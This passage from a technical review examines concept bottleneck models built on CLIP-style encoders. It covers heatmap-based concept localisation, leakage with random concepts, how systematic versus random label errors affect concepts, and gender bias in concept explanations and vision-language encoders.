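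The information is lost in the cosine comparison of the two vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore learned a matrix that transforms the text vectors before the comparison, which raised accuracy from 58% to 95% without changing either encoder. The gain was smaller on a benchmark with real photos, where accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%. The matrix also made ordinary classification of single objects slightly worse.

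Their experiments used captions rather than CBMs, but they suggest that learning a concept from labelled photos, as post-hoc CBMs can do, might recover information that CLIP's text-based score misses.

### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a different repair, which they call CHILI. It also leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, but it works on the image side.

The image encoder they study is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head gathers information from the patches and adds it to a running summary, and the final summary becomes the image vector. Since the image vector is a sum of contributions, its similarity to a text is also a sum:

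S = Σ A(l,h,i) + ε

Here A(l,h,i) is the amount that patch i adds to the score through head h in layer l, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and patches. The remainder ε is the part of the score that doesn't come from attention heads. For any one head, the values for all patches form a heatmap that shows where in the image its part of the score comes from.

CHILI turns these heatmaps into a new concept score in four steps:

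1. It smooths each heatmap by replacing every value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, which in vision transformers tend to hold information about the whole image rather than about that spot.
2. It compares the heatmaps with known outlines. For each training image, CHILI picks a random concept that is present, marks the patches where the heatmap is above its own average, and computes the intersection over union (IoU). This is the area shared by the marked patches and the true outline, divided by the total area they cover together.
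3. It gives each head a weight w, the average of 1 − exp(−α · IoU), where α is a constant. The weight is 0 for a head that never overlaps with the outlines and grows as the overlap improves.
4. It assigns the share w of each smoothed heatmap to the object and the share 1 − w to the context. Adding up the object shares gives the new concept score, and a CBM trained on these scores replaces the original one.

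The method needs no further training of CLIP, but it needs outlines of the concepts, and avoiding such annotation was a main reason for using CLIP. It also weights attention heads rather than image regions, so whatever a highly weighted head picks up from the background still counts toward the object score.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the photos from their first test to measure how well each score separates images with the concept from images of the same class without it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random photo with the concept scores higher than a random photo without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that was also designed to find the heads responsible for such errors.

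| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI does best on all three datasets, but even at its best it ranks four in ten pairs in the wrong order. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete. Their method doesn't account for the influence of earlier layers on later ones and assumes that each head has only one role.

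CHILI also outlines objects and parts better than the unweighted heatmaps. On ImageNet, the mean IoU rose from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects and from 46.2% to 47.7% for parts. But this test needs a true outline for comparison, so it can't show what the heatmap looks like when the part is missing.

Using the object score in a CBM lowered class accuracy only slightly, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet, and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the tiny drop on CUB as a sign that the bird itself, rather than its surroundings, drives the predictions. But given the AUROC of 0.533, the new scores may still mostly reflect the species.

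### What better localisation can't fix

One model can be better than another at naming concepts that are present but worse at locating them. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, VLG-CBM's top bird concepts were present more often than those of the label-free CBM. But VLG-CBM's heatmaps covered the right body part 54% of the time, compared with 65% for the label-free CBM.

Some localisation results look much better. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports that the heatmap for "a blue-gray body" pointed to the right place in 96.7% of cases for one species, the indigo bunting. But the body is most of the bird, so a heatmap that only locates the bird will usually count as correct.

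Even a heatmap centred on the beak doesn't prove that the score depends on the beak. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that the features at one location can contain information from elsewhere in the image. They therefore train their CBM so that a concept's score falls more when they obscure the concept's region than when they obscure another part of the image. Restricting each score to a small patch of the image doesn't ensure that the score depends on the right part either. When Saralajew and colleagues tried this with species-level labels, the model used the bird's head to score concepts for its body, wings and tail.

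Some concepts have no specific location in an image. "Nocturnal" may be a useful fact about an owl, but nobody can outline it in a photo. For "crowded" or "symmetrical", the outline might be the whole picture, in which case a good overlap gives very little information. An entry such as "NOT black wings" has no region to highlight if no wings are in view.

A score can also be based on the correct region of an image but the wrong features within it. In the earlier example with nurses, CLIP's ideal score was higher for women than for men in the same clothes. A heatmap for "nurse" could cover the person perfectly in photos of a woman and a man dressed alike, and the scores would still differ.

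## Why can a model be accurate when its concepts are wrong?

A CBM can classify well with concepts that are wrong or even meaningless, so high class accuracy doesn't show that its concepts are sound. This may be surprising, because a CBM predicts the class from its concept scores alone, and bad scores should lead to bad predictions. The first CBMs gave no reason to expect otherwise. Koh and colleagues trained them on human labels and found no trade-off between concept accuracy and class accuracy.

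One reason is that a concept score can carry more information than a yes or a no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows this with artificial data that has two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The boundary between the classes cuts across the concepts, so a classifier given the true concepts gets only 74.5% of the classes right, compared with 60% for guessing. An extractor learned to predict the concepts with 87.0% accuracy, and a classifier trained on its scores got 95.9% of the classes right. The scores vary with a point's position, and the classifier can use this information even though none of the concepts is named for it. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

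### Two linear layers make one

In a label-free CBM, a matrix W_c turns the network's features h(x) into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into class totals. Leaving out constants,

W_f · (W_c · h(x)) = (W_f · W_c) · h(x) = W · h(x)

The two layers amount to a single matrix W applied to the features. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem. If the scores preserve enough of the features, training W_f can reproduce any ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

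Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has one feature for dark plumage and one for a yellow beak, and that a good total for "crow" is 3 · plumage − 2 · beak. Someone adds two nonsense concepts, "qkfns" and "tihgu", whose scores happen to be plumage + beak and plumage − beak. The class layer can recover the good total exactly:

0.5 · qkfns + 2.5 · tihgu = 3 · plumage − 2 · beak

For a bird with a plumage value of 2 and a beak value of 1, both sides equal 4. The classifier is as accurate as before, but its explanation now gives "tihgu" as the main reason.

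Tapli and colleagues tried this on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They replaced the usual concepts with random strings of letters, and in another test with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". The linear CBMs still classified more than 85% of the images correctly with either set. A linear classifier trained on the same ResNet-50 features without concepts reached 91.3%.

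### How many meaningless concepts are enough?

The two matrices can always be combined into one, but that alone doesn't make the concepts irrelevant, because the number of concepts matters. With a single concept, every class total would depend on one number, and most of the information in the features would be lost.

Srivastava and colleagues prove how much. Let d be the number of features and k the number of concepts, each a random weighted sum of the features. Take any linear classifier that works on the features directly, with weights w for one class. The best imitation that uses only the k random scores has an expected squared error of

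E(k) ≤ λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. At that point, the scores form a system of equations with enough equations to solve for every feature. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, so they had more than enough concepts for this, provided that the strings' scores were sufficiently different from one another.

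Fewer may do. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a network's features tend to vary together, so that they occupy only a small part of the space available to them. In the simplest case, every feature vector a is a mixture of m fixed patterns, a = U·z, where the columns of U are the patterns and z contains the m amounts. If P is the random matrix that produces the scores s = P·a, then

a = U · (PU)⁺ · s

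where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here solves the equations for z. This almost always works once there are at least m concepts. A network with 512 features that are all mixtures of 50 patterns would need only 50 meaningless concepts, not 512. For features that lie on a curved surface with m dimensions, the number needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d.

Real networks seem to stay accurate with random concepts when they have enough of them. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with random concepts on images of birds, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and artificial shapes. As they added concepts, class accuracy approached that of the same network without a bottleneck, and the original features became easier to reconstruct from the concept scores. CBMs with real concepts did only marginally better than CBMs with the same number of random ones.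 An auditor can run the same comparison as a control.

### When a concept is a class under another name

The theorem assumes that the class layer may use every score. A class layer limited to a few concepts is much less able to reconstruct the features, so sparse explanations should leak less. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this on the bird dataset in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Ignoring signs, they counted how many of the largest contributions to each class total make up 95% of the sum of all its contributions, then averaged this count over images and classes.

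VLG-CBM failed the test because it came close to the ordinary network's 76.7% accuracy even with random words as concepts, using an average of only about 1.5 of them. This happens because of how it gets its labels. Grounding DINO searches each photo only for the concepts that the language model listed for that photo's class. If "black wings" is only on the crow list, only crow photos can get a positive label for it. Learning to predict that label is then nearly the same as learning to recognise crows, so replacing "black wings" with a random word hardly changes the task.

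This may also help explain why VLG-CBM's top concepts are so often present in the photo. If a unit labelled "black wings" actually recognises crows, the label will usually fit the photo because crows have black wings.

When De Santis and colleagues had Grounding DINO look for every concept in every photo, accuracy dropped substantially. With five concepts per decision, real concepts gave 69.1% accuracy, only slightly more than random words. With ten or more, that advantage largely disappeared even in their own method, which takes its concepts from the network's features. Sparsity reduces leakage, but they acknowledge that CBMs with random words remain far more accurate than chance.

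### What a non-linear layer changes

Tapli and colleagues propose putting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between the two linear layers of their concept encoder. The encoder and the class layer then no longer multiply out to a single matrix. The researchers train the encoder to reproduce a VLM's concept scores, as in a label-free CBM.

With this change, the choice of concepts affects accuracy. On ImageNet100, replacing real concepts with random words lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, from about 85% to roughly 60%, but guessing would give only 1%. The ReLU makes class accuracy a more sensitive test of the concept vocabulary, but it doesn't prevent leakage.

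It also makes the model less accurate. To compensate, Tapli and colleagues train the CBM to match the class totals of an ordinary linear classifier, a method called distillation.

| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

Distillation has its own risk because it rewards the CBM for matching a classifier that doesn't use concepts. Tapli and colleagues say distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

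They also compared four image networks, each combined with concept scores from four VLMs. The table gives class accuracy on ImageNet100.

| Source of concept scores | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary linear classifier) | 91.3% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| CLIP | 89.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| SigLIP | 90.1% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| FLAIR | 87.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
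| SAIL | 85.6% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the Perception Encoder raises accuracy by 6 to 8 points with any of the VLMs. Changing the VLM while keeping the same network changes accuracy by 3 to 5 points. So the accuracy of these CBMs depends more on the network that supplies the features than on the VLM that supplies the concepts.

CLIP and SigLIP give higher class accuracy, but that doesn't mean their concept scores are better. Tapli and colleagues separately measure how well a vocabulary suits a dataset. They take the 100 highest concept scores for each image, convert them into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and at most 4.61 if all are equal. With SAIL, the entropy was 3.66 for the real ImageNet100 concepts and 4.50 for the Roman law terms. With CLIP, it was 4.479 and 4.480. For birds, CLIP even gave the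 Roman law terms slightly lower entropy than the human-written bird attributes. Yet CLIP gave higher class accuracy than SAIL with all four networks.

The measure is limited because a few concepts can stand out and still be wrong. But on this evidence, someone who picked a VLM by class accuracy would choose CLIP over SAIL, even though only SAIL clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts.

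### Which label errors does a concept layer learn?

Leakage explains how a classifier can be accurate without meaningful concepts, but it doesn't explain when errors in the extractor's labels produce a wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues use the gradient, the rate at which the training loss changes with each weight, to derive a condition for when this happens.

Consider a single concept. The network's activations for an image are a, the concept layer's score is θ·a, the extractor's label is c̃ and the true label is c\*. The extractor's error is δ = c̃ − c\*. With a squared-error loss, the derivation has four steps:

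1. For one image with label c, the loss ½(θ·a − c)² changes with the weight θⱼ at the rate (θ·a − c)·aⱼ.
2. Training on the extractor's labels ends when this rate averages zero over all images, so mean[(θ·a − c̃)·aⱼ] = 0 for every activation j.
3. With the same weights, the rate for the true labels is mean[(θ·a − c\*)·aⱼ]. Adding and subtracting c̃ splits it into mean[(θ·a − c̃)·aⱼ] + mean[(c̃ − c\*)·aⱼ].
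4. The first part is zero by step 2, which leaves mean[δ·aⱼ].

The learned weights are best for the true concept only if the extractor's error multiplied by each activation averages to zero. This happens if there are no errors, or if the errors are unrelated to anything the network detects. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for a broad family of losses that includes the usual one for yes-or-no labels.

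Their example of a systematic error is an extractor that predicts "boat" wherever there is water. Suppose there are 100 photos and the network has two activations, one that equals 1 when a photo shows water and another that equals 1 when it shows a hull.

| Photos | Number | True label | Extractor's label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Water, no boat | 30 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
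| Boat on land | 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error times the water activation averages 30/100 = 0.30, and the error times the hull activation averages −10/100 = −0.10. Because neither is zero, the layer would have to lower its weight on water and raise its weight on hulls to get closer to the true concept. Training on the extractor's labels won't make those changes, because a weight of 1 on water and 0 on hulls fits the labels perfectly. The unit called "boat" becomes a water detector that is wrong about 40 of the 100 photos, and more photos of the same kind won't correct it.

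Now suppose the extractor makes just as many errors but at random, giving each photo the wrong label with a probability of 40%. Over many photos, the labels average 0.6 for those with a boat and 0.4 for those without, whether or not there is water. The layer learns to output these averages as its scores, so a cutoff of 0.5 classifies every photo correctly.

Random flips don't strictly meet the condition from step 4. An error can only be −1 on a boat photo and +1 on any other photo, so the errors are still related to the hull activation. The flips shrink the gap between the scores from 1 to 0.2, but the order stays the same, and rescaling the scores, as many CBMs do anyway, restores the gap. Only errors that average zero for each kind of photo, such as random noise added to a continuous score, cancel completely.

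### The experiment with coloured shapes

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the theory on Elements because the true concepts in its images are known. It is a set of generated pictures of objects, such as a red striped square on a white background. The concepts are shape, colour and texture, and there are 36 classes. They first trained a small image network on pictures of the same kind, then froze it.

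They trained concept layers on four sets of labels: the true labels with 25% random noise, and labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3, a newer image model that can also be matched with text. They then measured class accuracy both with a class layer trained on the scores as usual and with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. The rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

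| Source of the labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifiers are all nearly perfect, so their accuracy does not reflect the differences in the other columns. The predictions of the layer trained on labels with random noise differed from a quarter of those labels, which were the wrong ones. The layer trained on CLIP's labels matched its training labels somewhat better but got only 56% of the true concepts right, because it had also learned CLIP's errors.

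Grounding DINO has the best concept accuracy of the three pretrained models but by far the worst result under the correct rule, barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues observe that it struggled to detect most of the concepts, which would explain both results. Each picture has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from it. With three shapes, three colours and four textures, for example, a model that always answered "no" would be right about seven of the ten concepts, but its answers would not help identify the class. Average concept accuracy can therefore be misleading too if most of the correct answers are "no".

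CLIP and DINOv3, by contrast, have low concept accuracy but get a fair result under the correct rule. Their scores probably often rank the right colour or shape highest, even when the cutoff between yes and no is wrong.

Post-hoc CBMs that learn concepts from labelled example images can fail in the same way even when every label is correct. When the examples were abstract patterns that looked unlike the task's images of shapes, the concept layer was 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% accurate on the shapes. The trained classifier was again 100% accurate, while the correct rule was 21% accurate. If a simple classifier can easily tell the example images from the task's images, that gives some warning of this problem.

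### Can the correlation rank the extractors?

The derivation suggests comparing extractors by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues averaged the absolute correlation over all pairs of concepts and activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest average, so they call it the preferred source of labels under this criterion.

| Extractor | Average correlation (lower is better) | Class accuracy, correct rule |
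|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.142 | 0.04 |
| CLIP | 0.152 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.155 | 0.78 |

Their own results contradict this choice. The correlation ranks the three extractors in the reverse of their order under the correct rule, and the one it ranks best performs little better than guessing.

Three extractors are too few to conclude that a low correlation is a bad sign, and their correlations differ by only 0.013. But the result does show that correlation alone can't rank extractors. The theory doesn't really imply that it could, because the quantity in step 4, the average of δ·aⱼ, depends on the size of the errors as well as their pattern. A correlation removes the size. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that concepts go wrong when the errors are both large and correlated. Averaging over all the activations may hide even more, since errors that follow just one of them can ruin a concept.

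Their comparison of concept directions was also uninformative here. They measured the cosine similarity between each learned concept's direction in the network's activations and the direction learned from true labels. The similarity was 0.05 or less for all three extractors, but it was only 0.02 for the layer trained on random noise, even though that layer got 98% of the concepts right.

The results for the individual extractors can't be assumed to hold for photographs, because CLIP and Grounding DINO were trained mostly on natural images, which look very different from plain shapes on a white background. Grounding DINO made no errors on "triangle" and "blue" but missed much of the rest, and it is unlikely to do the same on photos of birds. The extractors' errors are still systematic on photographs, though. On 50 attributes from the bird dataset, with human labels as the reference, the errors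 of all three extractors correlated significantly with the network's activations. Randomly flipped labels produced no more significant correlations than expected by chance. But no test used a correct rule for the birds, so we don't know how much damage the systematic errors do there.

### When random noise does harm

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about random errors. They flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability and trained CBMs in the style of Koh and colleagues. On the bird dataset, class accuracy fell from 74.3% with the original labels to 57.7% with 10% noise, 50.4% with 20% and 4.0% with 40%.

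The difference is partly due to what the researchers trained. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted one linear layer on top of a frozen network, and such a layer has little capacity to memorise individual wrong labels. Park and colleagues retrained an entire network, InceptionV3, on about 6,000 photos. The errors in the boat example cancel out only over many photos, because an average of 0.6 is hard to tell from 0.4 with only a few. Wrong labels affect rare attributes most. If 5% of photos have an attribute and 40% of the labels are flipped, 38% of the photos get a false "yes" and only 3% get a correct one.

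The noise harmed some concepts more than others. Average concept accuracy on the birds fell only from 96.5% to 85.4% at 40% noise, but about a quarter of the concepts accounted for most of the loss. On those, the model was right 39.6% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights all came from that quarter.

The noise had also damaged the class layer. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its correct value, the model trained on clean labels classified 99.8% of the birds correctly, and the model trained with 40% noise only 53.1%. The Elements experiment excludes this kind of damage by design because it uses the correct rule. The two studies are compatible because random errors cancel for a simple concept layer with enough data but can still badly damage a CBM trained end to end on a small dataset.

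Park and colleagues also tried flipping neighbouring concepts together and flipping labels within groups such as wing colour, and got results similar to those for independent flips. Neither method depends on what else is in the photo, so neither tests errors like labelling a boat as present wherever there is water.

Koh and colleagues also trained CBMs to learn the concepts and the classes jointly, with a single combined loss. Park and colleagues repeated their test with this method on the birds and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photos of 50 kinds of animals. With 40% noise, the results were as follows.

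| Dataset and training | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, separate | 85.4% | 4.0% |
| Birds, joint | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| Animals, separate | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| Animals, joint | 57.4% | 81.7% |

On both datasets, the model with the worse concepts predicts the class much more accurately. In joint training, the class labels also shape the concept scores, so the scores can help tell the classes apart even when the scores no longer match the concepts they are named after. Someone who used only class accuracy to choose a model for explanations would choose the wrong one on both datasets.

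Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which of the bird attributes each species has. Its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Random yes-or-no guesses would agree more often, so the figure probably counts only attributes marked as present. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's answers still classified 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 57.7% for one trained on human labels with one in ten flipped at random. ChatGPT answered per species, so any mistake was the same for every photo of that species. If ChatGPT wrongly says that a species has a red crown, the CBM can learn to predict a red crown in photos of that species, and the false concept then helps it classify the bird correctly.

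## Do stereotypes about people enter the explanations?

The earlier calculation, in which a woman scored higher for "nurse" than a man in the same clothes, used invented numbers. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) looked for gender bias in a real CBM that recognises what people in photos are doing.

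Their photos come from ImSitu, a dataset that labels each image with an action, such as "frying", and the people, objects and places involved. They kept the 200 most common actions and inferred each person's gender from ImSitu's word for whoever performs the action, such as "uncle" or "bride". This left 20,792 photos, of which 10,794 show men or boys. The genders are almost balanced overall, but within a single action the more common gender makes up 61.54% of the photos on average.

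They built the CBM much like a label-free CBM, with a vocabulary from GPT-3, but used CLIP's cosine similarities directly as the concept scores, as LaBo does. The vocabulary had 1,976 concepts before the last filter, mostly objects and places such as "kettle" and "beach".

### Measuring bias amplification

If most photos of cooking show women, even a perfect model will predict "cooking" mostly for women. Tong and colleagues therefore use bias amplification, a measure from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). It measures how much better someone could guess gender from the model's predictions than from those of an equally accurate model whose mistakes are random.

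Suppose there are 100 photos of cooking, 60 of which show women, and 100 photos of repairing, 60 of which show men. Two models each classify 80% of the photos of each action correctly. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other misclassifies only men who cook and women who repair.

| | Photos predicted as "cooking" | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 60 women, 40 men | 60% |
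| Random mistakes | 56 women, 44 men | 56% |
| Mistakes that follow gender | 80 women, 20 men | 80% |

The bias amplification of the model whose mistakes follow gender is 80 − 56 = 24 percentage points.

Tong and colleagues compared their CBM with a dense network trained on CLIP's image features and with zero-shot CLIP, which picks the action whose name best fits the photo.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
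|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Dense network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% |

Zero-shot CLIP wasn't trained on ImSitu, so such training can't explain its 7.12 points. But a model's mistakes can correlate with gender even if the model doesn't detect gender. In a hypothetical example from Tong and colleagues, the men in photos of "painting" mostly paint walls and the women mostly paint pictures. A model that confuses wall painting with repairing would then misclassify more men, regardless of what they looked like.

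The CBM amplifies bias by only half a point less than the dense network and is 2.6 points less accurate. Tong and colleagues expected a larger reduction in bias because a layer of concepts should in theory hide details such as faces. The linearity problem described earlier may explain why the reduction is small. The CBM has more concepts than the 512 numbers this version of CLIP uses to represent an image, so the concept scores can preserve nearly everything in the image vector, including signs of gender.

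### Surgeons, nurses and clay

Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict gender instead of actions and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. The top ten concepts for men included "a surgeon", "a necktie", "a football" and "usually done with force". The top ten for women included "a nurse", "a midwife", "a blouse" and "a blow dryer".

A necktie or a blouse may be in the photo, but "a surgeon" and "a nurse" are more worrying. The two can look much alike in an operating theatre, so an explanation that used these concepts could misdescribe a person's job because of their gender. The list comes from a classifier trained to predict gender. It shows that the concept scores contain information about gender, but not how often explanations of actions use it. Tong and colleagues didn't count how often an explanation lists "a nurse" for a woman and "a surgeon" for a man doing the same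 thing.

The lists also contain concepts with no obvious connection to gender, such as "clay" and "a mat" for men and "a goal" for women. Some of these may reflect what is in the photos. If more men than women handle clay in ImSitu, for example, "clay" is a useful clue to gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier only on lists of objects detected in photos from four other datasets, and it predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time.

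This doesn't easily explain "a goal", because "a football" is on the men's list and both scores should rise in photos of a football pitch. A linear classifier can give one concept a positive weight and the other a negative weight, so that whatever the scores have in common largely cancels out. The remaining difference may correlate with gender for reasons that neither name describes. A large weight on "a goal" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the women in the photos are near goals.

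### Why deleting the biased concepts didn't help

The CBM correctly labelled a photo of someone frying food as "frying", and the largest contributions, including "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", make sense. But 332 concepts had non-zero contributions, and the smallest 307 added up to about as much as the largest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25 concepts for each class, the prediction changed to "cooking", so a user who saw only those 25 wouldn't know why the model predicted "frying". The many small contributions could also carry information about gender, although this photo doesn't show that they do.

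Tong and colleagues then tried deleting biased concepts. They asked a language model to rate how strongly each concept is associated with gender, removed the 46 with the highest ratings, and retrained the CBM. To their surprise, its bias didn't decrease. They suspect that the new model picked up gender from the remaining concepts.

The linearity problem could also explain this. If the remaining concepts are many and varied enough, a weighted sum of their scores can reproduce the deleted score for "a necktie", just as two nonsense concepts could reproduce the total for "crow". The penalty that keeps most weights at zero makes an exact reconstruction unlikely, but an approximate one may be enough to reveal gender.

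Deleting concepts worked slightly better without retraining, because the old weights stayed fixed. When Tong and colleagues set the scores of the 50 concepts that best predicted gender to zero at test time, bias amplification fell by 0.5 points. It fell by 0.3 points when they did the same with the 46 concepts chosen by the language model. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points in both cases.

Research on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, also suggests gender is hard to remove one concept at a time. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses" to a CLIP-based classifier's gender predictions. But *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which uses a different method to break images into concepts, found no single concept that correlated strongly with gender. Suppressing several biased concepts together raised accuracy for the worst-performing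 group by 10.4 points. One of these concepts covered only dark hair, and another focused on the eyes, perhaps because of make-up.

### Keeping fewer scores and training against gender

A more successful repair keeps only the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. With k = 30, the CBM was 37.5% accurate, compared with 12% for a CBM that used a stronger penalty on the weights to get down to about 31 concepts. The filter may help for the same reason as the ReLU in the previous section. It removes different scores for different images, so the model is no longer equivalent to a single matrix, and patterns among the many low scores are lost. The filter also needs no gender labels.

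Adversarial training does require gender labels. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the model's output, while the model learns to predict the action and to make the adversary's predictions as inaccurate as possible. Tong and colleagues applied this method to all three trained models.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
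| Dense network, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Original CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Original CBM, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM with top-k filter, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias from the dense network before adversarial training to the repaired CBM. A fairer comparison is with the dense network after the same training, which gives a 13% reduction, from 7.21 to 6.29 points, with almost the same accuracy.

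This supports their argument that CBMs can improve on opaque models, though only modestly. They also argue that a CBM makes the repair easier to inspect. For "frying", adversarial training increased the contributions of concepts clearly related to frying and reduced that of "a kitchen timer", which fits cooking just as well as frying. But some of the largest weight changes were for concepts unrelated to frying, so the concept names don't fully explain what the repair changed.

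The study covers one dataset and two genders. Tong and colleagues expect CBMs to reduce bias related to race and age too, or at least not to increase it. They couldn't test this because ImSitu has no labels for either.

### From captions to encoders

Tong and colleagues measured a complete CBM. Most other researchers have measured only the encoders, which shows what stereotypes a CBM could inherit but not whether its explanations contain them.

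Researchers can trace much of the gender bias to the captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the LAION-400M dataset. The classifiers labeled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed.

They then took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated how often images captioned with each word show women rather than men. They compared this with how much closer the word is to images of women than to images of men in a CLIP model trained on the same data. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test images, so a linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias. This is good evidence that CLIP's associations largely follow caption frequencies, as the theory predicts.

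The resulting bias is large enough to notice in an image search. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) searched 10,954 face photos for 41 occupations and looked at the top 1,000 results for each. They measured Max Skew, the logarithm of the ratio between the more common gender's share of the results and the share expected without bias. CLIP's average was 0.335, which corresponds to results that are roughly 70% one gender. Switching off units in the text encoder that responded mainly to men or mainly to women reduced the average to 0.162, or about 59%.

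In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP responsible for such bias. For each attention head in the last four layers, they found the five texts that best described its output and had ChatGPT suggest a label for what the texts had in common. They then switched off the heads for which three language models agreed that all five texts fitted the label.

In a mid-sized version of CLIP, this reduced the average skew for race from 0.646 to 0.556. The most over-represented racial group went from appearing about 1.9 times as often as expected to about 1.7 times. The gender skew fell only from 0.402 to 0.382. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 68% to 52%. None of the ten heads' labels, which included "Locations", "Colors" and "Animals", mentioned gender or race, so someone looking for biased heads by name would probably have missed them.

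Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads most important for performance are also the main source of social bias, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. When they switched off these heads, gender skew on the face photos fell in all six models, but race skew rose slightly in one. On a second dataset, gender skew more than doubled in one of three models. They compared the effect on accuracy with that of switching off random heads, but report no such comparison for bias. A model that becomes worse at matching texts with images may return more random results, which would lower the skew even if other heads caused it.

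### Do newer encoders do better?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 encoders on a typical concept, blond hair. They had to decide from text alone whether people in CelebA were blond. Each encoder's score is its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, usually blond men.

SigLIP models averaged 87.0% and SigLIP 2 models 86.4%, compared with 71.0% for models with the standard CLIP design. The Perception Encoder, which gave the highest class accuracy in the comparison by Tapli and colleagues, averaged only 72.3%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The larger model did worse in 16 of the 26 comparisons where only model size differed.

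SigLIP 2 also shows that changing the training data can reduce a specific bias. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often a model associates a random object, such as a car, with men rather than women. One SigLIP model did so more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for the SigLIP 2 model of the same size. The test measures a general preference for men, so it doesn't show whether the model still associates "nurse" with women.

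*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that multilingual versions of CLIP had stronger gender stereotypes than the English-only models, even when tested in English.

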